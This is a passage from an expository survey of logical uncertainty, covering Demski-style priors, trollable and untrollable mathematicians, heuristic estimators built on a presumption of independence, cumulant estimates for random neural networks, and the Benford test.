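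*A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues that this version can't even learn how often a biased coin lands heads. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, and its tosses are encoded as sentences. A program that prints the first 1,000 results correctly needs, on average, about 881 bits, because each toss has an entropy of 0.881 bits. A program that skips those tosses and starts at toss 1,001 needs only enough bits to specify where to start, perhaps twenty. Since each extra bit halves a program's weight, the programs that skip the tosses vastly outweigh those that print them correctly. The prediction for the next toss therefore comes mostly from programs that the earlier tosses never tested.

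The post presents this as a proof sketch with a gap, because it does not fully deal with programs that predict some tosses and skip others. These programs seem unlikely to help, since a program can gain trust only by making predictions that could fail, and each prediction lowers its weight compared with making no prediction. The post suggests that the original process has the same fault.

### The safest score in every model

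Garrabrant also tried a different approach, which extends the worst-case argument for maximum entropy from a list of worlds to all the sentences of a language. Give each sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), with the weights adding up to 1. In a model of the axioms, a belief state P gets the score

Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) over the true sentences + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)) over the false ones.

The best possible score is 0, and a person who gives every sentence a probability of 1/2 scores −1 in every model. Garrabrant's rule is to choose the belief state whose lowest score over all models is as high as possible. He proved that exactly one such belief state exists and that it is coherent. The proof of coherence uses the fact that any incoherent belief state can be changed to score better in every model. The size of the possible improvement also measures how incoherent the belief state is.

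In Dai's example, suppose that only U and its n cases carry weight. In one model all these sentences are true, and in another they are all false. Moving any probability away from 1/2 lowers the total of the two scores, so the safest belief state gives each sentence probability 1/2. The implications no longer lower U's probability to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). But if the person proves some cases and recalculates, U still has probability 1/2. If they condition instead, a single confirmed case makes U certain, because U and Q(1) can both have probability 1/2 only if they are always true together. Giving weight to compound sentences such as "Q(1) but not Q(2)" changes these results, so what the person learns about U from a case depends on the weights.

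Garrabrant did not think this prior was nearly as good as either version of Demski's, but he published it because of its mathematical properties. It is also defined by all the models of the axioms, so someone who adopted it would already be certain of every theorem.

### Guessing the rule behind the labels

Manfred's own upgrade was to let the reasoner look at the formula, or at least at its length. In his example, a robot hears that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd", without knowing what the word means, and has to say how likely it is that 9 is "odd". If every way of labelling the numbers is equally likely, the answer is 50 percent. Then the robot learns one more fact, that a test of only 14 characters decides which numbers are "odd". It now gives equal probability to every valid 14-character test, discards the tests that disagree with the examples, and looks at the rest. Many of these are long-winded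 ways of writing a few simple rules, so simple rules get most of the probability. In Manfred's illustration the answer rises to 65.1 percent. (The people who set the problem secretly meant "prime", so 9 is not "odd" in their sense.)

This is still a maximum entropy calculation, but over formulas instead of labels. It also handles a known frequency sensibly. Someone who learns that 90 percent of the numbers in a range have Q discards every formula with a different frequency, and most numbers then get a probability near 0.9, though some get less. If exactly one number lacks Q and a short formula picks it out, a number with a short description is more likely to be the exception. Manfred argued in the workshop discussion that giving such numbers a lower probability is correct, and it is, provided the person knows that the formula is short. Hahn's worry was about sequences with no short formula,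 where there is no basis for treating numbers with short descriptions as more likely exceptions.

The drawback is that the reasoner must know what each formula does. That may be possible with 14 characters, but for longer formulas the reasoner has to estimate what they imply about 9. This is a case of logical uncertainty, so the method has to use itself to make the estimate. Manfred also admits that the people who pose problems don't pick formulas at random.

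### What no program can learn from cases

Hutter and colleagues constructed belief states that approach certainty about a general statement as more of its cases turn out to be true. Demski's process fails to do this. The constructed belief states satisfy the Gaifman condition, which means that the probability of a general statement is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases all hold. But in arithmetic no program can compute such a belief state, or even approach one by successive corrections.

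To see why, suppose that each statement about particular numbers that a calculation can settle has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Adding "for all x" to the front of such a statement makes a general one. If the general statement is true, every case has probability 1, so the limit is 1. If it is false, some case has probability 0, so the limit is 0. The same reasoning applies each time another "for all" or "there exists" is added to the front. The condition therefore gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true statements. A formula could describe whatever a program's successive guesses settle on, so no program's guesses can settle on these probabilities.

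A person might ask for less, and require confirmation only for statements like Goldbach's conjecture, which have a single "for all" followed by something a calculation can check. A program can manage that by believing each one more and more until an exception turns up. Will Sawin and Demski found what it costs, in a 2013 result that MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises. Given some plausible coherence properties, such a program ends up with arbitrarily low probabilities for certain true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". (That there are infinitely many twin primes is a statement of this form: for every number there is a larger pair.)

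The reason is similar to the one above. If a statement of this form is false, then for some x, no y works. That fact is a true statement with a single "for all", so its probability approaches 1 and the probability of the original statement approaches 0. If every true statement of the form stayed above, say, 1 percent, we could tell the true statements from the false ones by where the program's probabilities settled. By a standard result of logic, no program can separate them in this way. Some true statements must therefore end below 1 percent, and the same holds for any other threshold.

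Any computable method must either stay uncertain about some true general statements or come close to denying others, so it would be unfair to reject Demski's process merely because it stops short of certainty. Dai's objection is different, because a method that never raises the probability of U above 1/2 by checking cases fails at something programs can do.

### Proofs chosen to mislead

The examples with ten equations and with the last digit of a prime showed how the choice of theorems can move a probability when all truth assignments start out equally likely. Favouring short sentences does not prevent this. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* contains a theorem, due mainly to Garrabrant, about every computable belief state that respects "and", "or" and "not", gives no theorem probability 0, and changes by conditioning on what has been proved. It shows that a "troll", who tells someone with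 such a belief state only truths but chooses which ones, can push the probability of any unsettled sentence A as low or as high as they like.

The troll looks for a theorem B that the person hasn't proved, and that has a probability of at most 1/2 given A. They then prove "A implies B", which is true because B is. This removes the possibilities in which A is true and B is false, and keeps all those in which A is false. So

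new odds of A = P(A and B)/P(not A) = P(B given A) × old odds of A,

and the odds fall by at least half. Ten such proofs take A from 1/2 to 1/1,025 or less. When B₁ to B₁₀ are the cases of a general statement, this is Dai's example, in which the person does it to themselves. To raise A, the troll proves "not A implies B" for theorems that seem unlikely if A is false. By alternating, they can make the probability swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 for as long as A remains unsettled.

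A suitable B always exists. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program that computed these probabilities could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

Mathematicians react to implications in this way. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, and learning this makes some people doubt the axiom. Their doubt is reasonable if the consequence is a fair sample of what the axiom implies, but less so if someone searched for a consequence that would cause doubt.

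*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* argues that a troll needn't search very hard, because theorems with less leverage are enough. If each one multiplies the odds by 0.9, seven of them more than halve the odds. The more practical worry is that people choose what to prove next, and may mislead themselves even without a troll.

### Treating the order of proofs as evidence

The person who looked only for theorems about the digit 3 went wrong by ignoring how they had chosen those theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's simple way to account for that choice. He uses Demski's process, but checks new sentences only for conflicts that truth tables can reveal. He then treats the order of the resulting list as the order in which the person will learn its sentences. When they prove their fifth theorem, they condition on "this sentence came fifth" instead of on the sentence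 alone.

After each proof, the probability of A is then the chance that the process, continuing from the theorems proved so far, will settle on A. Either A or "not A" could always be the next sentence drawn, so this chance is at least the weight of A in the draw and at most 1 minus the weight of "not A". If the process draws each of them one time in a hundred, the probability of A stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until a proof establishes A or "not A".

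Dai's example comes out much more mildly. An implication from U to a case counts against U only in runs where the process rejects the case before it reaches U. Suppose it is equally likely to draw U, each of the n cases and each of their negations, and ignore all other sentences. The probability of U is then

(2 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(2n + 2),

which is about 0.23 for three cases and 0.09 for ten, compared with 0.11 and 0.001 under maximum entropy. It can't keep falling towards 0, because the weights of all sentences add up to 1 and most cases must therefore be much less likely draws than U.

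Eisenstat's probabilities also converge as the person proves more sentences, and the final values depend only on which sentences the person eventually proves, not on the order of the proofs. If those sentences include every theorem, the final belief state is coherent. A program can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy at every stage.

But this protection limits learning. In Eisenstat's process, the next draw depends only on which sentences are still consistent with the list, so a thousand confirmed cases do not make the next one more likely. Proving all the cases that U is known to imply restores it only to 1/2, and a property that held for 900 of 1,000 checked numbers gets probability 0.5 for the next. So on both of the original tests, Eisenstat's prior gives the same final answers as equal weights. The guarantee is also weak for long sentences. If each extra bit halves the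 weight, the probability of a 100-bit sentence can still fall to about 10⁻³⁰. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* calls it unnatural to distinguish in this way among infinitely many sentences that seem essentially the same, such as the cases of one formula.

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tries to restore the learning. The process now also draws small programs that act as rules. Each reads the list so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit. Rules that reject a proved theorem drop out, and the remaining rules help predict what comes next in proportion to their weights. Such a rule can be "Trust whatever this machine prints" or a partial check of consistency. The partial check would allow a person to stay uncertain about a complicated circuit's output even after proving how each component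 works, whereas equal weights and Eisenstat's original version both make the person certain of it.

Appel describes these properties as probable but unproved, and soon found a gap. A rule can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation, and the process then discards it. As a result, a person who looks far enough ahead becomes almost certain that a sound rule will eventually stop holding. Logical inductors, which are belief states that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit, do not use conditioning to learn from proofs.

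### Is simplicity information?

In Manfred's dialogue, the robot refuses to favour simple patterns because it doesn't want to make up information. It is right by its own measure. For U and three cases that it provably implies, nine truth assignments are consistent with the implications, and giving them equal probabilities yields an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The simplified version of Demski's process puts 1/2 on the assignment where U is true and 1/16 on each of the other eight. This gives an entropy of 2.5 bits, which is 0.67 bits lower, and nothing in the pool accounts for the difference.

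But the person knows more than the pool contains. Consider the labels "has Q" and "lacks Q" for 1,000 numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign them, so equal probabilities have an entropy of 1,000 bits. If the person knows that a formula of 14 characters fixes the labels, and the language has 50 symbols, then there are at most 50¹⁴ possibilities, and the entropy is at most about 79 bits. Spreading belief evenly over all the labellings ignores more than 900 bits of information that the person already has. So when a formula is known to fix the labels, a preference for simple patterns mostly reflects information left out of the list of atoms. Ignoring that information is the same mistake as giving equal probabilities to the totals of two dice.

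It is harder to say how much of this information to count. The person usually knows the formula itself, not just its length, and the formula together with the axioms determines every label, so counting all of it leads back to logical omniscience. As a compromise, a limited reasoner can count only the fact that the formula is short, at least while the formulas are short enough to work through.

The exact weights are also a choice. Patterns involving primes are shorter in a language with a single symbol for "prime" than in one that has to spell out the definition. Mathematicians have shaped their notation around patterns that turned out to matter, which gives some reason to trust it, much as Williamson trusts ordinary languages. Unrelated conjectures have no common formula, and the person has no such reason to think that the shorter ones are more often true. If they do think so, their best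 evidence is how often short conjectures have held up before, and a pool of theorems cannot include that record.

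## Estimating a computation by presuming independence

Someone who treats Goldbach's conjecture as an atom cannot use its content. A number theorist would start from how common primes are. An even number n splits into two smaller numbers in about n/2 ways, and a number of roughly that size is prime with probability 1/ln n. If the two parts of a split are prime independently of each other, about n/(2 ln² n) of the splits consist of two primes. For n near a million that is about 2,600 splits, so it would be very surprising if there were none, and the expected number grows with n. This estimate makes the conjecture plausible before anyone has checked any cases, though it doesn't prove it.

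In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for general rules for this kind of reasoning. They start from the presumption of independence, the rule that someone who knows of no link between A and B should estimate P(A and B) by multiplying their estimates of P(A) and P(B). Maximum entropy gives the same answer in this case, but Christiano and colleagues apply the rule at each step of a computation instead of spreading probability over truth assignments.

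### Twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random x from 1 to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If we presume these events are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases. If we also presume that different pairs are independent, there are infinitely many pairs with probability 1, though nobody has proved that infinitely many exist.

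The estimate needs a correction because the remainders of x and x + 2 when divided by small primes are not independent. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 4/9. For x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16 and the one for 7 is 35/36. Later factors get closer to 1, and the product of all the factors is about 1.32. The corrected estimate is therefore 1.32 N/ln² N. A conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture agrees with the numerical data, but mathematicians expect it to be extremely hard to prove.

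The only primes x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. The same initial argument predicts N/ln² N such pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. The factor for 2 is 0, which reduces this estimate to 0.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can go wrong. It can be off by chance. The first formula predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and the corrected one predicts about 1.6. There are four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. By the corrected estimate, four or more pairs would turn up about 7 percent of the time, so this is no reason to doubt the method. The estimate can also go wrong because someone notices a link that nobody had considered, such as the one between x and x + 1. The probabilities cover only chance, so "probability 1" here means "certain, unless we have missed a link", which is a much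 weaker claim than coherent certainty.

The mathematician Terence Tao had already described the method as two heuristics in a 2012 blog post. The basic heuristic is to treat events as independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. The advanced heuristic is for events that have an obvious correlation but no other suspected one, and it is to treat them as independent given whatever causes the obvious correlation. The factor of 1.32 comes from the advanced heuristic, with the remainders of x as the cause.

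Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

### Revising an estimate

Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. To estimate the chance that a solution exists, Christiano and colleagues consider, for each a, the numbers between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. They work out how many have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and how many are nth powers, and presume that the two properties are independent. For n = 4, this gives a chance of 2.8 percent. The estimate moves up and down as people make further observations.

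| Observation for n = 4 | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b no larger than a | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of further small cases lowers the chance of a solution to about 0.01 percent. The changes in the table are small, and none of them changes the conclusion that there is probably no solution.

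For n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1 that there is a solution, and predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search finds none. By the method's assumptions, this would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time, but the real reason is that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula. Once the small numbers are known to contain no solution, there can be none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

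Christiano and colleagues expect this to be typical. When the facts persistently contradict an estimate, they think someone can find a link that the estimate missed. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find an argument that explains this. Primes and their powers, counted together, should split evenly between the two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often to compensate. Such cases are encouraging, but the general claim is hard even to state without defining what counts as an explanation.

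### What an estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues are looking for a program they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal expression for some quantity and a set of arguments, and quickly returns a best guess. A proof checker is similar, but returns no result until it receives a complete proof. The estimator needs a set of arguments because no single argument is conclusive. One person may give a reason to raise the estimate, and another a reason to lower it. People or other programs have to supply the arguments.

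They want an estimator with six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
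5. Repeating the arguments or rearranging them changes nothing.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" in general. Both closely resemble two of Paris and Vencovská's principles of common sense. The third lets the proposal avoid logical omniscience, because the estimator has to respect a proof only after someone has presented it, much as with a pool of proved results.

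An estimator can easily give estimates that contradict each other. Suppose its arguments are proofs of upper and lower limits on a quantity, and its estimate is the midpoint between the best limits so far. Let A and B be complicated quantities that are each either 0 or 1. If nobody can prove anything else about them, the estimator gives 1/2 for AB, where independence would suggest 1/4. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

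### A circuit with three inputs

They suggest circuits of logical gates as a testing ground, where the task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random. Their example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and outputs 1 only for the combinations 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1. The true probability is therefore 2/8. The following wiring behaves in this way:

1. S is 1 when exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1.
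2. L is 1 when S is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
3. R is 1 when S is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
4. The output is 1 when exactly one of L and R is 1.

Presuming independence at every gate, S is 1 with probability 1/2, and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1 with probability 3/4. This gives L a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and R has the same. The estimate for the output is then

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64,

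which is nearly twice the true value of 16/64.

The figures of 3/8 are correct, so the error comes from the last gate. L and R share the input S, and when S is 0 they are both 0. We can follow Tao's advanced heuristic and treat them as independent given S. When S is 1, each of them is 1 with probability 3/4, so exactly one is 1 with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since S is 1 half of the time, the new estimate is 12/64. This is closer but now too low, because L and R also share z₂. When S is 1, L and R are both 1 if z₂ is 1, and exactly one of them is 1 if z₂ is 0. Accounting for both shared inputs gives the exact answer, 1/4.

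Maximum entropy would also give 1/4, because the output is 1 in two of the eight truth assignments that fit the gates. But with 256 inputs there would be 2²⁵⁶ assignments to count, while presuming independence takes one short calculation per gate.

SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, is a circuit of about this kind, with a 256-bit output. Suppose we want to know whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If the intermediate values are independent, each input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. We would learn almost nothing about whether such an input exists by trying inputs at random.

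### From two quantities to three

When nothing links the quantities, the default is to multiply their probabilities. Choosing a default is much harder when someone knows how each pair is linked and wants an estimate for three or more together. Christiano and colleagues consider this problem the largest obstacle to their project.

Their best attempt uses cumulants. Write E[X] for the average of X. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is 0 when they are independent. The third-order cumulant is the part of E[XYZ] that is left after we subtract everything the averages and covariances account for:

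κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Higher orders work in the same way. The proposed default is that any cumulant nobody has information about is 0.

For quantities that can take any value, the cumulant default agrees with maximum entropy when the averages and covariances are given, because the maximum entropy distribution is then normal and all its cumulants above the second order are 0. For claims that are true or false, the two methods differ. In the earlier example, three alarms each go off on 20 percent of days, and any two go off together on 10 percent. Each covariance is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the cumulant default gives the triple alarm a probability of 0.008 + 3 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.044. Maximum entropy gave 0.068, and both figures are consistent with these frequencies.

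But the default can also give impossible results. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.1 and no two of them can be true together. Each covariance is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, and setting the third-order cumulant to 0 gives

P(A and B and C) = 0.001 − 3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = −0.002.

Maximum entropy correctly gives 0, because excluding the pairs removes every world in which more than one claim is true. The cumulant calculation uses only three averages and three covariances, and it does not ensure that any distribution over worlds has those values. Maximum entropy always yields an actual distribution, but it requires fitting all the constraints over all the worlds at once.

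Christiano and colleagues turn the presumption of independence into a method they call cumulant propagation. It applies to computations that add and multiply random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. At each step, the program calculates the average of the new quantity and its covariances with earlier ones, along with higher cumulants if there is time to compute them. An argument, in this method, is a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Suppose z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the computation multiplies z by itself. If the program uses only averages, it estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0. If someone points out that both factors are the same number, the program adds the covariance of z with itself and gets the correct average, 1.

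This method has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. It can give negative estimates for squares, which are never negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The method presumes it is 0, and so estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² at 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. But X and Z must be strongly correlated, because both are strongly correlated with Y. Maximum entropy sets their covariance at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average of the square 0.42.

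Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 amounts to assuming that the uncalculated terms exactly cancel the calculated ones. In a simple version of this repair, the estimate of a sum also no longer always equals the sum of the estimates.

Maximum entropy is not always practical, because there is no known fast way to compute some of its estimates. For a long chain in which only the covariances of neighbours are known, a program can find the maximum entropy estimate in time proportional to the length of the chain. If we know how any five of six quantities behave together, a maximum entropy distribution for all six exists, but Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way even to approximate the estimate it gives.

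Entropy may also have no maximum. Suppose X has a variance of 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and a mean, third cumulant and fifth cumulant of 0. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 again gives a square a negative average. To increase entropy instead, we could keep almost all the probability on a normal distribution and put a tiny amount on a very distant value, which produces the large fourth cumulant. Making that amount smaller and the value more distant always raises the entropy further, but the entropy never reaches its limit, and the sixth cumulant grows to infinity. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a good estimator for such computations needs some other basis.

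### Valid arguments that mislead

A valid argument would sometimes make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nobody has worked out which. The natural estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

People who choose which arguments to present can distort an estimate far more. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each 1 or −1, with no visible pattern. The total will probably be within 200 of 0, but someone who calculates only the terms that equal 1 can push the estimate to about 5,000 without making a mistake. Calculating the remaining terms corrects the estimate, but with infinitely many terms a correction may be impossible. If the term in position x is 1/x^(2/3) or −1/x^(2/3), again with no visible pattern in the signs, the sum almost certainly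 converges. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity, so however many terms the estimate already includes, someone can push it as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to calculate next.

The problem remains even if two people argue for opposite sides. Suppose the numerators are 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so they still average 0. The person arguing for a high total can raise the estimate more with each term than the opponent can lower it, so the estimate rises forever. The problem also remains when the quantity is bounded. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, yet well-chosen arguments can make its estimate swing between those limits indefinitely.

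The remedy would be to consider how someone selected the arguments, as with the person who proved theorems only about the digit 3, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues still hope that the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities such as these sums. For twin primes, they want an estimator that, once it has the usual argument, still gives roughly 1.32 N/ln² N whatever misleading arguments people add. They say that if selection could spoil estimates of arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

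### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. For example, a person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Judy Benjamin fails this test because she could foresee that her probability for Blue might rise but would never fall.

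The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The simplest form of the requirement, called iterated estimation, is

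G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

After the first digit, for instance, the estimate of what the estimate will be after the second digit should be 90.5, the present value. A related requirement, error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are also parts of Π. In words, no estimate based on arguments already considered should help to predict the error in the estimate of Y. If one did, adding some multiple of it would give a better estimate of Y.

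Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which causes two difficulties. First, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having the program recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′) for them, whether or not its other estimates were any good. Second, the conditions give little help to someone designing an estimator, since even the simplest case involves the code of the program they have yet to write.

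Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that replaces the outer estimate with a real average over a known range of problems. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is 0. Suppose the problems have the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which can be predicted from c₁. The estimate is thus not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ corrects it.

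This suggests a way to combine arguments. If two arguments lead to different estimates, linear regression finds the weighted sum of them with the smallest average squared error, and adding a multiple of either estimate to that sum cannot reduce the error further. But the regression requires the correlation between the two estimates, which can be extremely hard to calculate.

Christiano and colleagues study the average product of n normally distributed quantities, each with an average of 0. This equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. Four quantities can be paired in three ways, and twenty in more than 650 million. An argument adds up some of these terms, using a shortcut that can cover exponentially many. Combining two such partial sums by regression requires counting the terms they share, which the paper shows can be as hard as counting the truth assignments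 that satisfy a list of logical conditions. So merging just two estimates can require the same kind of count that makes maximum entropy impractical for large pools of theorems. This result rules out only an efficient regression, but they conjecture that no other accurate way of merging the estimates is efficient.

Their second example is the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. Regression on three simple predictors is feasible and accurate, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive. A more natural way to combine the predictors avoids this but is not accurate. They conclude that requiring accuracy over a range of problems is unlikely to work, and leave open how to state the principle about errors properly.

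### Cumulants in random neural networks

The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety organisation where this work began, wants to use heuristic estimators on neural networks, partly to estimate the chance of rare failures that testing would miss. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where cumulants work well. The networks in the paper process a list of n numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of random weights and then applies a simple function to every entry, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The program can read the weights and has to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

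Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs, whereas the usual method is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. Their program starts from the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to some maximum order K. It does the multiplications exactly and approximates the function that follows them with a polynomial. A cumulant that involves the same entry more than once needs special treatment, because it does not become small as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues left out both this treatment and one other correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

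For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about n/ε² steps to reach an average squared error of ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes that the layers use polynomial functions and that ε is small enough. They also tested networks with n = 256 that replace negative numbers with 0. With two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, sampling did better once K reached 4.

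The advantage was clearest for rare events. In one test, the program estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, that many samples give a worse estimate than guessing a probability of 0. The cumulant estimates had a typical error of less than 30 percent even for events a hundred times rarer.

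These networks are a favourable case for presuming independence because their weights are independent random numbers and strong hidden links are unlikely. Training changes the weights and creates links. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random. They don't know whether the method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the error has to be very small. For trained networks, they expect that an estimator will need information about how training selected the weights.

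## Learning from computations already finished

A heuristic estimator needs someone to supply arguments about the quantity it estimates. But people also guess the result of a hard calculation from how similar ones turned out. If a quarter of the questions of a certain kind have had the answer yes, someone who has to judge the next one quickly would give yes a 25 percent chance. Scott Garrabrant and other researchers at MIRI based several theories on this habit in 2015 and 2016. They asked whether a reasoner's probabilities become accurate as the results of finished computations arrive, and stopped looking for a neutral belief state to start from.

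### Numbers that begin with 1

In many lists of numbers, the first digit is 1 much more often than 9. Benford's law gives the digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow it. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply the law to a sequence of powers of 3 that quickly become far too large to calculate. The first number is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the researchers doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit.

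Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that this digit is 1 can hardly do better than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if, within a time limit too short for calculating the digits, the probability it assigns to "the nth number begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The test assumes that these particular powers also follow Benford's law and that no fast program can predict their first digits. Both assumptions seem likely, but nobody has proved them.

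Maximum entropy over atoms fails the test. If the pool of proved results contains nothing about a number, "it begins with a 1" has probability 1/2. If the person proves that exactly one of the digits from 1 to 9 comes first, the probability falls to 1/9. The known cases make no difference, as with the property that nine numbers in ten have. If 30.1 percent of the numbers begin with a 1, proving this theorem makes the forecasts worse, raising the average logarithmic loss from 0.69 nats to 0.74. Always assigning probability 0.301 would give a loss of 0.61.

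Benford's law has an entropy of 2.88 bits over the nine digits, while equal probabilities have 3.17. Someone who adopts Benford's law therefore claims 0.29 bits more information than the pool supplies. That extra information comes from the record of smaller powers.

### Choosing what to compare with

A programmer could pass the Benford test by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a harder version, in which a program must find the right frequency for every sequence that has no quickly detectable pattern. Every sentence in such a sequence is provable or refutable, and the share of provable ones is close to p in any subsequence that a fast program can pick out. If the program is K bits long and has picked out m sentences, the share may differ from p by at most

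c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. The results of real coin tosses stay within a limit of this form with probability 1.

The algorithm that passes this version looks for a class of similar sentences and uses their record. For sentence number N, it works as follows:

1. Consider each of the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 as a candidate P.
2. List the short programs X that accept the sentence within the time limit. Each defines a class to compare it with, such as sentences about the first digits of powers of 3.
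3. List the short programs Y that also accept the sentence. Each picks out a part of a class in which the frequency might be different.
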